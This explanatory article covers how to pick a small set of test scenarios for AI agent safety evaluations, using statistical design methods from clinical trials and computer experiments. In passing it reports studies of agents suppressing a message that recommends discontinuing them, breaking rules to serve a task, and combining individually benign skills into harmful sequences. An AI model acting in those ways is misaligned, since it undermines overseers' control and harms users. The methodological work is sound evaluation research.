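# Choosing a small set of scenarios for AI safety evaluations: experimental design, Bayesian quadrature and sharp behavioural thresholds

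## What does it mean to summarise a model's behaviour with a few scenarios?

A safety evaluation is an experiment in which an evaluator puts an AI model in a situation, lets it act, and records whether it does something it should not. Increasingly, the model is an agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as email or a web browser. An agent's behaviour depends on the goal in its instructions, the tools it has, who is asking and how long the task runs. Nobody can test every combination, so evaluators test a few, and their readers draw conclusions about the rest. Statisticians faced the same problem decades ago with computer simulations that were too slow to run at every setting. They developed methods for choosing which settings to run, and some of their terms also apply to safety evaluations.

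### Scenarios and the response surface

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of the scale. This study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how often agents take actions on their own that humans would disapprove of. The researchers built 11 office-like environments. In one, the agent sorts a chief executive's messages and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the agent. Within each environment, they independently varied 12 conditions, including whether the agent has a stated goal, whether it faces replacement, whether humans will review its actions, and the calendar date. Each condition had between two and eight possible values.

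A **scenario** is one full setting of all such conditions. The **parameter space** is the set of all scenarios the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. The 12 conditions can be combined in 7,372,800 ways, and the 11 environments would bring the total to about 81 million if every condition fitted every environment (a few did not). Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 samples across 23 models, or about 27,000 per model. So one of the larger experiments of its kind covered, at best, one scenario in 3,000 for a typical model.

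The **response** is the model's measured behaviour in a scenario. It is usually a failure rate over repeated runs, because a language model may act differently when given the same input twice. The **response surface** is the function f that gives the response for every scenario in the parameter space, tested or not. With two numerical conditions, f can be pictured as a landscape whose height is the response, and testing a scenario measures that height at one point.

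An evaluator can estimate a model's responses in untested scenarios by fitting a **surrogate**, a statistical model that takes little computation to run and predicts those responses from the tested scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues used a logistic regression, in which each condition multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by a fixed amount, whatever the other conditions are. *Sensitivity Analyses of Clinical Trial Designs* (Han, Arfè and Trippa, 2022) uses the same approach in medicine. There, a scenario is a set of unknowns, such as the drop-out rate and the size of the drug's effect, and a response is a measure such as the trial's chance of detecting that effect. A neural network replaces most of the simulations during the search for a good set of scenarios to report.

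### When are two scenarios similar?

A test of one scenario bears on another only if something links the two. The usual link is the **smoothness assumption**: similar scenarios give similar responses. Its standard mathematical form is the Lipschitz condition,

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L × distance(a, b)

where a and b are any two scenarios and L is a fixed number. In words, the responses in two scenarios cannot differ by more than L times the distance between them. Suppose L is half a percentage point per turn of conversation. Then two scenarios that differ by ten turns, and in nothing else, can differ by at most five points, and a failure rate of 2% at 30 turns guarantees a rate of no more than 7% at 40. When L is small, a few tests cover a lot of ground. When the surface jumps at some number of turns, as real models sometimes do, no finite L will serve, and a test just short of the jump is no guide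 to what lies just past it.

The evaluator is not given the value of L. Two tests with very different responses can show that a proposed L is too small, but no finite number of tests can show that it is large enough, because the response may change more steeply between the tested scenarios.

Defining the distance between scenarios is also a problem, and for AI agents probably the harder one. Turns and context length (the amount of text the model has in view) are numbers, but roles and tools are categories, so arithmetic can't settle whether switching from coding assistant to medical adviser is a bigger step than adding fifty turns. Engineers face the same mixture. Shahrokhian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Design for Contour Estimation from Computer Experiments*, mention a knee-prosthesis study whose inputs include the type of prosthesis. In the surrogate they use, the expected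 correlation between two scenarios has a common part, which fades as the numerical inputs move apart, plus a further part for each category on which the scenarios agree. The data determine how much each part counts. This replaces some of the evaluator's judgement with estimates, but only once there are data, and only for the conditions the evaluator thought to list.

The limited evidence on agents suggests that surface resemblance between scenarios is a poor guide to how similarly a model will behave in them. Järviniemi and colleagues found that rephrasing the user's instructions hardly changed behaviour, while changing the instructions about what deserved escalation, or making a security alert sound more theatrical, had large effects. A distance that counts altered words would therefore badly misjudge which scenarios are similar. A distance based on what a change means for the task should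 do better, but someone has to decide what matters to the task, and readers who decide differently will also disagree about how much of the parameter space a set of tests has covered.

### What the reader wants to know

A set of scenarios can be good for one purpose and bad for another. For example, an imaginary assistant might fail in 0.1% of short conversations, 1% of medium ones and 30% of long ones, where these make up 95%, 4% and 1% of its use.

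Someone who wants to forecast the number of incidents needs the average failure rate in use, which is 0.435%. The tests used to estimate it must reflect how often each kind of conversation occurs, either through the number of tests of each kind or through weights applied to the results. Long conversations still need care because they are rare but contribute 0.3 of those 0.435 percentage points. A random sample of 100 conversations from actual use would include no long ones more than a third of the time.

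Someone else may ask what the assistant is capable of doing at all, and so want the range of behaviour across scenarios. One conversation of each length does the job, with no weights. (The plain average of those three results, about 10%, would be absurd as a forecast.)

A company deciding where to cap the length of conversations needs to know the **failure region**, the part of the parameter space where the response exceeds a stated limit, say 5%. The three conversations that showed the range so well place the edge of this region only somewhere between medium and long, which is little basis for choosing a cap. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a textbook chapter on exploratory modelling, describes the same problem in planning studies that compare a 5% rise in energy demand with a 30% rise. If the larger rise has dire consequences, the two scenarios don't show where between them the trouble starts.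 To find out, the evaluator has to run many tests near the suspected edge, and most of those tests would add little to an estimate of the average.

Statisticians choose the next test according to what they want to learn. In *Design of Computer Experiments for Optimization*, Bingham, Ranjan and Welch (2016) use the same kind of surrogate in two cases. To find the best site for a tidal turbine, they place the next run where they expect the largest gain over the best site so far. To map which volcanic eruptions would send a flow one metre deep over a critical location, they choose a point near the predicted boundary where the prediction is still uncertain.

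A reader can also go wrong by using results gathered for one purpose to answer a different question. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no bad behaviour in the first versions of their environments, so they modified the environments until some appeared. That is a sensible way to learn which conditions make bad behaviour more or less frequent, but the resulting failure rates don't estimate the rate in ordinary use. This is one reason the study focuses mainly on relative changes.

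### Changing one condition at a time

The natural way to use few scenarios is to fix a baseline, change one condition, record the result, and restore the baseline before changing the next. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of practice in investment modelling, most non-specialists take "sensitivity analysis" to mean this method. It is attractive because any change in the result must come from the one condition that changed.

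Now imagine an agent with the following failure rates.

| | Narrow tool access | Broad tool access |
|---|---|---|
| **No long-term goal** | 0% | 0% |
| **Long-term goal** | 0% | 80% |

Under the one-at-a-time plan, the evaluator starts at the top left, tests three cells, finds 0% in each, and concludes that neither condition matters. These results are compatible with a Lipschitz constant of L = 0, a flat surface, but the true L is at least 80 points per changed condition. One more test, with both changes made together, would have exposed the problem.

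Such combinations occur among agent "skills", add-on capabilities that reviewers usually vet one by one. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* that skills which look harmless alone can do harm in sequence, because one skill's output or authorisation carries over into the next.

The effects of single changes do not determine their joint effect, even when each is visible. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put agents in dilemmas where breaking a rule would serve the task, and measured a baseline misalignment rate of 70.3%. Leaving the goal implicit lowered the rate to 44.2%, and a prompt to reason as a utilitarian raised it to 98.7%. If both changes were made together, adding their effects in percentage points would give a rate of about 73%, while multiplying the odds ratios, as a logistic regression does,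 would give about 96%. Both calculations are reasonable, and we cannot choose between them using the single-change results.

The choice of scale also affects how reassuring it is to find no interactions, meaning cases where one condition changes the effect of another. Järviniemi and colleagues tested for a few, found none that were significant, and looked no further, partly because they expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects. But their model measures effects on the scale of odds. Suppose an agent fails once in 40,000 runs at baseline, and a long-term goal and broad tool access each multiply the odds of failure by 400. Either one alone raises the failure rate to about 1%, and twenty runs at that rate would show no failures about four times in five. Together they raise it to about 80%. There is no interaction on the odds scale, yet the evaluator would see almost no failures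 unless both conditions were present.

Changing one condition at a time covers less of the parameter space as the number of conditions grows. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, picture the space as a cube with the baseline at its centre. One-at-a-time changes reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point they reach lies within the sphere that just fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half the cube in three dimensions, but only a quarter of one percent in ten. For the 12 conditions in the UK study, a one-at-a-time plan would visit 42 of the 7.4 million combinations. Järviniemi and colleagues instead drew every condition at random for each test, so that all of them varied at once. Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time changes only when the response surface is proven to be linear, and evaluators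 of AI agents have no such proof.

### Noise and ignorance

Suppose an agent fails in 3 of 20 runs of one scenario. The measured rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from 3% to 38%. More runs of that scenario would reduce this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about scenarios nobody ran. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) uses the terms "intrinsic" for the variation between runs and "extrinsic" for ignorance of the response surface. A thousand runs in each of the three safe cells of the table above would give three precise estimates of zero but leave the other scenarios untested.

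Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, put numbers on the difference, using coding problems in place of safety scenarios. They ran 16 models on 99 problems, five times each under two prompts. If a benchmark has N problems and the model attempts each one R times, the variance of the average score is

(σ² + μ/R) / N

where σ² is the variance of the true success rate from one problem to another and μ is the average variance between runs of the same problem. As R grows, the second term vanishes and the first stays where it was. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14%, and for the most variable model by 23%. The reason is plain in the raw results: on about 80% of problems a model either passed all five times or failed all five, so repetition had little left to average out. The study used a low sampling temperature,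 a setting that makes a model's output less random, and a higher one would leave more noise for repetition to remove.

Repeated runs are more useful for other questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares pairs of models on identical questions, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Run-to-run noise is typically the larger part of the variation that remains, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a new model beats its predecessor on a fixed set of scenarios has good reason to repeat them. For the broader task of predicting a noisy surface, *Controlling Sources of Inaccuracy in Stochastic Kriging* (Wang and Haaland, 2017) recommends balancing repeats and new locations based on how large the noise is relative to the variation of the surface.

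Adding scenarios doesn't remove every kind of uncertainty. If an evaluator uses one prompt template and one automated judge throughout, more scenarios won't show how much the results depend on those two choices. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows in simulations that the variance from such choices does not shrink as the number of test items grows, so the usual confidence intervals become more misleading on larger benchmarks.

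The formula from Zhou and colleagues also treats the problems as random draws from a wider population. Scenarios that an evaluator picked by hand are not random draws, so dividing by N is not justified for them. A surrogate can supply an error estimate instead, but that estimate depends on the surrogate's assumptions. In the tidal-turbine example, Bingham and colleagues began with 20 well-spread runs of a simulator and fitted a surrogate that treats each result as exact, so noise played no part. At the next site, the surrogate predicted 123.5 megawatts with a standard error of 5.67, but the simulator returned 159.7, more than six standard errors away. The first 20 runs had all landed where the surface was comparatively flat, so the surrogate's error estimates were suited to flat regions.

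## How do clinical-trial statisticians choose sensitivity scenarios?

A clinical trial's power (its chance of detecting a drug that helps), length and cost depend on the size of the drug's effect, the speed of enrolment and the number of patients who drop out. Planners don't know these values when they judge the trial's design, so they run a sensitivity analysis. They choose several scenarios, each a set of values for the unknowns, simulate the trial many times in each, and put the resulting power, length and cost in a table for colleagues and regulators.

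### Tables chosen by hand

*Bayesian adaptive clinical trial designs for respiratory medicine* contains a typical table of scenarios, for a trial of two kinds of breathing support. The six scenarios cover no effect, several degrees of benefit, and harm, and each is easy to interpret. But all six assume that seven-day mortality in the control group is 16%, so the table doesn't show how the trial would perform if that rate were much higher or lower.

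Adding scenarios increases computing time. Gentile, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Q-approximation of operating characteristics of clinical trial designs*, work through a case with 27 candidate designs and 25 scenarios. At 10,000 simulated trials per combination and one second per trial, the comparison takes more than 1,800 hours of computing. They warn that planners may respond by examining only a narrow set of scenarios, which puts the drug's development at risk. Planners can also save computing time by changing one thing at a time, which is how they typically compare variants of a design, according to *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*.

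In the draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2025), the US drug regulator and its counterparts abroad tell companies to cover the plausible range of assumptions and to justify that their grid of values is fine enough. The guideline's example of a justification is monotonicity. If a trial's power can only rise with the drug's effect, then the power at any effect size between two neighbouring grid values lies between the powers at those values, with no need to assume smoothness. Evaluators of AI agents can rarely rely on monotonicity. For example, a longer conversation may make a model more likely to break a rule or, if the user keeps restating the rule, less likely.

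According to the guideline, nobody can simulate every configuration of the secondary unknowns, even for the simplest trials. Someone therefore has to choose which scenarios to simulate, and Han and colleagues point out that regulators may suspect a company of choosing those that make its design look good. A table of 100 scenarios would ease that suspicion, but few people could understand it.

### The covering loss

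Han and colleagues replace the choice by hand with an optimisation that they call ROSA, short for Representative and Optimal Sensitivity Analysis. (Their paper came out in *The American Statistician* in 2024.) For a table of K scenarios θ₁, …, θ_K, they define a loss, here called the **covering loss**:

L(θ₁, …, θ_K) = max over θ′ of { min over k of D[f(θ′), f(θ_k)] }

Here θ′ is any scenario in the parameter space, f gives the responses in a scenario, and D measures how far apart the responses in two scenarios are. Each scenario's gap is the distance between its responses and the closest responses among the reported scenarios. The covering loss is the largest gap anywhere in the parameter space, and ROSA searches for the K scenarios that make it as small as possible.

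The imaginary assistant described earlier fails in 0.1% of short conversations, 1% of medium ones and 30% of long ones. If a table reports only the short and medium conversations, its covering loss is 29 percentage points, because the failure rate for long conversations is that far from the nearest reported rate. Reporting the short and long conversations instead reduces the loss to 0.9 points.

If each scenario is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its responses, the whole parameter space becomes a cloud of points. The covering loss is the smallest radius at which equal-sized balls centred on the K reported points cover the whole cloud. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a trial that compares the response rate on a new drug with an earlier estimate of the rate under standard care. Each scenario specifies the two true response rates, and its responses are the trial's power and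 expected number of patients. Six scenarios that vary both rates cover the cloud with smaller balls than six that vary only the rate under standard care.

Because D compares responses, the planner does not have to say how far apart two scenarios are, which is an advantage when testing AI agents. D still requires some judgement. Han and colleagues use a weighted sum of the absolute differences in each response, with weights that sum to one. Power lies between 0 and 1 while the number of patients may run to hundreds, so with equal weights on the raw numbers, power would barely affect D. Absolute differences also work poorly for rare failures. In a table with a loss of 0.05, a failure rate of 5% may stand in for one of 0.1%, which is fifty times lower. An evaluator who cares about that ratio would do better to measure D on a logarithmic scale, and would then have to decide how to treat rates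 of zero.

Regulators can also use the covering loss to check a company's choice of scenarios. With the company's simulator and parameter space, they can compute the loss of the company's table and compare it with the lowest loss possible for that number of scenarios. This would expose a flattering selection from the parameter space, but not a flattering parameter space, which the company usually chooses too. If the company excludes slow enrolment as implausible, for example, the loss calculation leaves out every scenario with slow enrolment.

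### How the search works

Computing the covering loss requires the responses in every scenario, which nobody has. Han and colleagues estimate them with **pilot runs**, small tests used only to choose which scenarios to report. The procedure goes as follows.

1. Choose about 1,000 pilot scenarios by Latin hypercube sampling, a random scheme that spreads the values of each unknown evenly over its range.
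2. Simulate the trial at least 200 times in each pilot scenario and average the results.
3. Train a neural network on these averages to serve as the surrogate.
4. Draw 200 fresh scenarios at random, simulate each of them 500 times or more, and compare the results with the surrogate's predictions. If they disagree, add pilot runs or try another kind of surrogate.
5. Search for the K scenarios with the smallest covering loss, using the surrogate's predictions at, say, 100,000 random scenarios in place of the whole parameter space.

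The pilot results can be rough. With 200 runs, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, but the network smooths over such errors by drawing on neighbouring scenarios, relying on the smoothness assumption. The scenarios in the final table need far more runs. The FDA draft suggests 100,000 or more per scenario for estimating the probability that a trial wrongly declares a useless drug effective. If the true rate is 5%, the standard error falls from 1.5 percentage points with 200 runs to 0.07 with 100,000.

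There are 2.63 × 10²³ ways to pick ten scenarios from 1,000, which is too many to try. Han and colleagues use simulated annealing, which starts from a random set of K scenarios and repeatedly nudges them all by random amounts. The algorithm keeps any nudge that lowers the loss, and keeps one that raises it with probability exp(−increase / T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. It keeps 82% of nudges that raise the loss by 0.02 when T is 0.1, but only 14% when T is 0.01. Accepting worse sets early on lets the search leave a set that no small nudge can improve but that is far from the best. The planner runs the search from several starting points and checks that the final losses nearly agree.

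### How many scenarios are enough?

The best table can be worked out by hand for a simple two-arm trial, and this gives a check on the algorithm. The only unknown is the drug's true effect, and the only response is the probability that the trial declares the drug effective. This probability rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the effect grows.

Each reported scenario covers the responses within L of its own, an interval of length 2L, so K scenarios cover a length of at most 2KL. Together they must cover the whole response interval, which has length 1, so L is at least 1/(2K). Dividing the interval into K equal pieces and reporting the scenario whose response is at the middle of each piece achieves this minimum. For K = 3, the best scenarios have responses of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and the loss L is 1/6.

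| Scenarios reported (K) | Smallest possible loss | Loss found by ROSA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 0.0167 | 0.017 |

The search came within about 1% of the best possible loss each time, in roughly ten seconds on a laptop. Han and colleagues suggest plotting this curve and choosing the smallest K with a tolerable loss. A planner who wants a loss of no more than 0.05 needs ten scenarios here. The loss falls by 0.05 between five and ten scenarios, but by less than 0.01 between twenty and thirty.

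A table with a small covering loss can still omit a scenario that readers need. According to *Dual‐Criterion Approach Incorporating Historical Information to Seek Accelerated Approval*, health authorities typically ask for the scenario in which the drug has no effect, because it gives the false-positive rate. In the two-arm trial that rate is 5%. The best three-scenario table omits this scenario because 5% is within 1/6 of the lowest reported response. A sensible planner would add such scenarios by hand and let the algorithm choose the others.

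### Several unknowns and several responses

Han and colleagues also tried the method on two trials that nobody could solve by hand. One has an interim analysis and stops early if results on a quick outcome, such as whether a brain tumour has grown within a year, make success look unlikely on the slower outcome that matters, such as survival at two years. The surrogate predicts the chance of declaring the drug effective and the average number of patients from seven unknowns: the enrolment rate, four response rates and two correlations. The researchers simulated 1,000 pilot scenarios 500 times each. They then checked the surrogate on 200 new scenarios simulated 100,000 times each, which took forty times as many simulations as the pilot. The surrogate accounted for 96% of the variation between the new scenarios (R² = 0.96).

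However, R² measures average fit, while the covering loss is a worst case. The surrogate could have an R² of 0.96 and still be badly wrong in a small region of the parameter space. If that region contains the most extreme response, the true covering loss is much larger than the estimate.

The researchers used this surrogate to test whether a simpler table would be enough. They fixed the enrolment rate and both response rates in the control group, leaving four unknowns to vary across the reported scenarios, but still measured the loss over the full seven-dimensional space. The loss rose modestly for every K they tried. Ten scenarios kept it under 0.2 either way, and a table with three constant columns is easier to read. The same comparison would be useful for AI agents. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, rephrasing the user's instructions hardly changed behaviour, so using one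 phrasing throughout the table might increase the loss only slightly. The evaluator has to vary the phrasing in the pilot runs to find out.

The other trial was a cancer study with eight unknowns. Partway through, it can restrict enrolment to patients with a particular biomarker. It has three responses: the chance of continuing with those patients only, the chance of continuing with everyone, and the chance of finding no benefit. For each response, Han and colleagues compared the best table for that response alone with a single table chosen for all three. The shared table's loss was less than 10% higher in every case, which favours using a single table. But the three responses are closely linked, because a trial that continues with only some patients cannot also continue with all of them, and a trial that stops early cannot show a benefit. A single table might work less well for two AI responses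 with less in common, such as the rate of deceiving users and the rate of helping with a cyberattack.

The number of scenarios needed depends on how many responses vary independently, and only indirectly on the number of unknowns. With one response, halving the loss takes twice as many scenarios. With two independent responses it takes about four times as many, and with three about eight times. Eight unknowns that all raise or lower a single response can still be summarised in a short table. The number of unknowns matters at the pilot stage, when the surrogate is fitted to capture how they combine.

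### Worst gap or average gap?

The covering loss gives an absurd scenario as much say as a likely one. A trial planner who expects patients on standard care to survive for a median of 8.5 months may not want to spend a row of the table on the possibility that they survive for two. Han and colleagues offer a variant for this situation, the average loss

L̃(θ₁, …, θ_K) = E over θ′ ~ g of { min over k of D[f(θ′), f(θ_k)] }

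where g is a probability distribution over scenarios, based for example on earlier trials. The only change is that an average over g replaces the maximum. (The same two criteria appear in facility location, the problem of placing warehouses near customers.) For an AI model in deployment, the natural g is the **usage distribution**, which says how often each scenario is expected to occur.

Suppose the evaluator of the imaginary assistant can report two conversation lengths. With the earlier shares of use (95% short, 4% medium and 1% long), reporting the short and long conversations gives an average loss of 0.036 percentage points, against 0.29 for the short and medium ones, so the long conversation stays in the table. If only one conversation in 10,000 were long, and the rest of that 1% were short, the average loss for the short and medium conversations would be 0.003 points, making them the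 better pair. The table would then omit the long conversation, and the highest failure rate shown would be 1%. The covering loss would keep the long conversation however rare it was. This makes it the safer choice for harm that someone might cause deliberately, since an attacker can make rare scenarios happen as often as they like.

### A response that jumps

When a response changes abruptly, the covering loss can be zero whether or not the reported scenarios show where the change happens. Suppose an agent never fails in tasks of up to 120 turns and always fails in longer ones, and the parameter space runs from 1 to 200 turns. A table with results at 5 and 195 turns shows failure rates of 0 and 1. Every other scenario matches one of these rates exactly, so the covering loss is zero, but a reader learns only that failures start somewhere between 5 and 195 turns. A table with results at 120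 and 121 turns also has a loss of zero, and it shows exactly where failures start.

If the failure rate instead rose steadily from 0 to 1 over the same range, the best two scenarios would have a covering loss of about 0.25, and reducing the loss to 0.05 would take ten scenarios. By this measure, the agent with the sudden jump is much easier to summarise. A small covering loss means that every response resembles some reported response, but the reader still can't tell which reported scenario represents each of the others.

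Han and colleagues mention that D could include more than the responses, and a natural extension would add a penalty based on the distance between the scenarios themselves. This would spread out the reported scenarios, but it would bring back the problem of defining that distance. In the example, it would put one scenario near the middle of each side of the step, at about 60 and 160 turns, so the step could still be anywhere in the hundred turns between them.

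All of this assumes that the pilot runs found the step. Suppose an agent fails only under a particular combination of conditions occupying 0.1% of the parameter space. A thousand random pilot scenarios would all miss it 37% of the time. The surrogate would then predict zero everywhere, and a table with one scenario would have an estimated loss of zero and a true loss of one. The 200 fresh scenarios in the check would miss the combination 82% of the time. The 100,000 random points in the search wouldn't help either. About a hundred of them would fall in the failure region, but the surrogate supplies the responses there too.

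If the pilot runs land on both sides of a step, the neural network will probably fit a steep slope in place of the jump. A search for three scenarios would then look for predicted responses of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, all of which lie on the slope. Real tests there would give 0 or 1 and might, by accident, locate the step quite well.

The trials in the paper did not raise this problem, although their rules include many sharp cut-offs. The cancer study, for instance, changes course when an estimated ratio of risks falls below 0.6. Each response is an average over many simulated trials with different random patients. The estimate falls below the cut-off in some of these trials and above it in others, so the average changes gradually as the unknowns change. Randomness may smooth a language model's results much less, since repeated runs of the same problem mostly agreed in the coding tests described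 earlier.

### What could replace cheap simulation?

ROSA depends on simulations that take almost no computation. At the smallest sizes that Han and colleagues suggest, the pilot uses 200,000 simulated trials and the check another 100,000. An evaluator who followed the same procedure would need 300,000 full agent runs per model, about eleven times the roughly 27,000 samples per model in the UK AI Security Institute's study.

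Part of the saving can come from running each scenario fewer times. Fitting a surrogate does not require an accurate failure rate for each pilot scenario, so an evaluator can spread 27,000 runs across nearly as many scenarios, with about one run in each. The UK researchers did something close to this by drawing every condition at random for each test. Evaluators can also start from older models' results if the new model's response surface has a similar shape.

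The evaluator can also reduce the time and computing each run takes by using shorter tasks, imitation tools or a quick automated judge. Gentile and colleagues found a similar shortcut for simulating clinical trials. In their example, a trial with 50 patients succeeds if the data make it at least 90% probable that more than 40% of patients respond to the drug. The usual simulation generates data for 50 patients and analyses them. These data affect the verdict only through the likelihood, a curve that shows how well each possible response rate fits them. The curve is close to a bell shape, so Gentile and colleagues skip the patients and simulate its centre and width directly. In their experiments, ordinary simulation needed 150 to 1,900 times as much computing to reach similar accuracy.

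That shortcut works because statistical theory describes how the curve varies from one trial to the next. No comparable theory connects an agent's behaviour in a five-step imitation of a task with its behaviour in the real task, which may take hours. An evaluator who uses short pilot runs therefore has to check the surrogate against full-length runs in new scenarios, and this check may use most of the full-length runs available. An evaluator who can run only a few dozen scenarios at full length has little data to fit or check a surrogate, and has to choose the scenarios before seeing any responses.

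## How should scenarios be spread before any response is known?

An evaluator who must choose all the scenarios before running any cannot target the places where failures are likely, so it makes sense to spread the tests out and leave no large part of the parameter space unexamined. Statisticians call the list of settings to run a "design", and one that is spread out in this way a "space-filling design". "Spread out" can be defined in several ways, which lead to different sets of tests.

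### Latin hypercube sampling

Latin hypercube sampling, which ROSA uses for its pilot runs, comes from research on nuclear reactor safety. *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (McKay, Beckman and Conover, 2000; first published in 1979) describes the procedure. To choose N scenarios, the method divides the range of each condition into N intervals of equal probability and draws one value from each. It then shuffles each condition's values separately and assigns one to each scenario. With five scenarios, and all conversation lengths from 1 to 200 turns equally likely, one conversation will have 1 to 40 turns, another 41 to 80, and so on. The same holds for every other condition, so the tests cover the whole range of whichever one turns out to matter.

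McKay and colleagues tested Latin hypercube sampling on a program that simulates the pressure in a water-filled pipe after it bursts. They estimated the average pressure 50 times, each time from 16 runs with four uncertain inputs. The estimates varied about a quarter as much as those from 16 purely random runs. Random sampling would need about 256 runs to match that, because its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. They also proved that a Latin hypercube does at least as well as random sampling when the output is monotonic in every input, but agents' behaviour often doesn't meet that condition.

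A Latin hypercube spreads scenarios across the range of each condition separately, but not across combinations of conditions. Suppose an agent fails only when conversation length and number of tools are both in the top quarter of their ranges. Sixteen random scenarios would miss this region 36% of the time, and a 16-scenario Latin hypercube would miss it 27% of the time. An unlucky shuffle can also line the scenarios up. With four scenarios and two conditions, one shuffle in twelve puts them all on a diagonal, so that, for example, longer conversations always come with more tools and evaluators can't separate the two effects. For this reason, Pronzato and Müller (2011), in *Design of computer experiments*, describe it as customary to search among the possible Latin hypercubes for one whose scenarios are also well spread in the whole space.

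### Minimax and maximin designs

That search needs a measure of spread. Johnson, Moore and Ylvisaker proposed two in 1990, both based on distances between scenarios. One uses the **fill distance**, the largest distance from any scenario in the parameter space to the nearest tested one:

h = max over x of { min over i of distance(x, xᵢ) }

Here x is any scenario and x₁, …, x_N are the tested ones. A minimax design minimizes h, while a maximin design maximizes the smallest distance between any two tests. Pronzato and Müller compare the two to ways of arranging tables in a restaurant. A maximin arrangement keeps diners from overhearing one another, and a minimax arrangement ensures a waiter is never far from a table.

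Suppose scenarios vary only in conversation length and number of tools, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, so that every scenario is a point in a square. With four tests, the maximin design puts one in each corner. The tests are at least 1 apart, but the centre of the square is 0.71 from all of them. The minimax design divides the square into quarters and puts a test in the middle of each. Neighbouring tests are then only 0.5 apart, but every scenario is within about 0.35 of a test.

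A small fill distance is useful because of the smoothness assumption. Take any untested scenario x, and let s be the tested scenario nearest to it. The distance between them is at most h, so the Lipschitz condition gives

|f(x) − f(s)| ≤ L × distance(x, s) ≤ L × h

Suppose the failure rate changes by at most half a percentage point per turn (L), and the evaluator tests conversations of 20, 60, 100, 140 and 180 turns in a range from 0 to 200. Every length in the range is then within 20 turns of a tested one. This distance is the fill distance, h. The failure rate at any length is therefore within L × h, or ten percentage points, of the rate at the nearest tested length. L × h also limits the covering loss, which measures gaps between responses rather than scenarios.

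If only the Lipschitz condition is known, no method can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than this one, although *Minimax and maximin space-filling designs* (Pronzato, 2017) calls it "rather naive". Suppose the failure rate is 30% in all five tests. At 40 turns, halfway between two tests, the true rate could be 20% or 40% without contradicting the results or the Lipschitz condition. Any prediction would be wrong by at least ten percentage points in one of those cases.

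The design with the smallest h gives the best guarantee whatever L is, so the evaluator can choose a design without knowing L. The evaluator needs to assume a value for L only to calculate the guarantee as a number.

Fill distance treats all gaps alike, but a surrogate predicts less accurately in some gaps than in others. *Minimax and minimax projection designs using clustering* (2016) reports that Johnson and colleagues showed that a minimax design minimises the surrogate's worst-case prediction error. According to Yu and Joseph's *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (2026), that result assumes that the responses in any two scenarios are almost uncorrelated. When responses are more strongly related, the surrogate's errors tend to be largest near the corners of the space, where it has to extrapolate. In agent evaluations, the corners include the longest task with the most tools and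 the least oversight, where prediction errors could be serious. A maximin design would test the corners, but when there are many conditions, maximin designs of moderate size often place every scenario there and so test each condition only at its two extremes. A Latin hypercube chosen to keep its scenarios far apart is a reasonable compromise.

### Computing a design

Finding the smallest gap between N tests takes only N(N − 1)/2 distance calculations, whereas finding the fill distance requires searching the whole parameter space for the point farthest from its nearest test. A minimax algorithm has to repeat that search every time it moves a test.

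If the evaluator has a finite list of candidate scenarios, farthest-first selection is a simple shortcut. It starts with one candidate and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything chosen so far. Its fill distance is never more than twice the best possible for the same number of tests. To see why, suppose it has chosen N tests and the worst-covered candidate is a distance h from its nearest test. These N + 1 scenarios are all at least h apart, because the algorithm always added a test at least that far from the earlier ones. If the best possible set of N tests has fill distance h*, two of the N + 1 scenarios must share a nearest test in that set, which puts them within 2h* of each other. So h is at most 2h*.

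More elaborate methods get closer to the optimum. Li (2026), in *Equivariant Geometric Graph Operators for Incremental and Generalizable Minimax Space-Filling Design*, trained a small neural network to move any set of points so that the largest hole shrinks. In an example with 50 points in a square, random placement gave a fill distance of 0.318, a strong conventional optimiser 0.1097, and a single pass through the network 0.1091. Starting from random points, the network beat the optimiser in six of nine test cases after two passes, and in seven when it kept the best result from several passes. It ran at least 530 times faster than the optimiser.

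The speed would rarely matter to someone testing agents, since the conventional optimiser takes tens of seconds and a single agent run can take hours. In Li's example, both methods cut the fill distance by about two-thirds compared with random points, and their fill distances differed by less than 1%.

### The cost of dimension

Whichever algorithm chooses the tests, the number needed to cover the space evenly grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Suppose every condition is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and every scenario must have a test within 0.1 of it on every axis. Each test then covers an interval of length 0.2 on each axis, so one condition needs 5 tests, five conditions need 5⁵ = 3,125, and ten need 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. The last figure is more than 300 times the number of samples per model in the UK AI Security Institute's study. Requiring a test within a straight-line distance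 of 0.1 is stricter. Pronzato gives a lower bound for this case by comparing the volume of the cube with the volume of the balls around the tests, and for ten conditions it is almost four billion tests.

Smaller sets of tests cover the cube less well than these figures suggest. A single test in the centre of the ten-dimensional cube is within 0.5 of every scenario on every axis. By this measure, even 1,000 carefully spread tests give no better worst-case guarantee, because improving on 0.5 takes at least 1,024. The cube has 1,024 corners, and any two of them differ by a full unit on some axis, so no test can be less than 0.5 from both on every axis, and each corner needs its own test.

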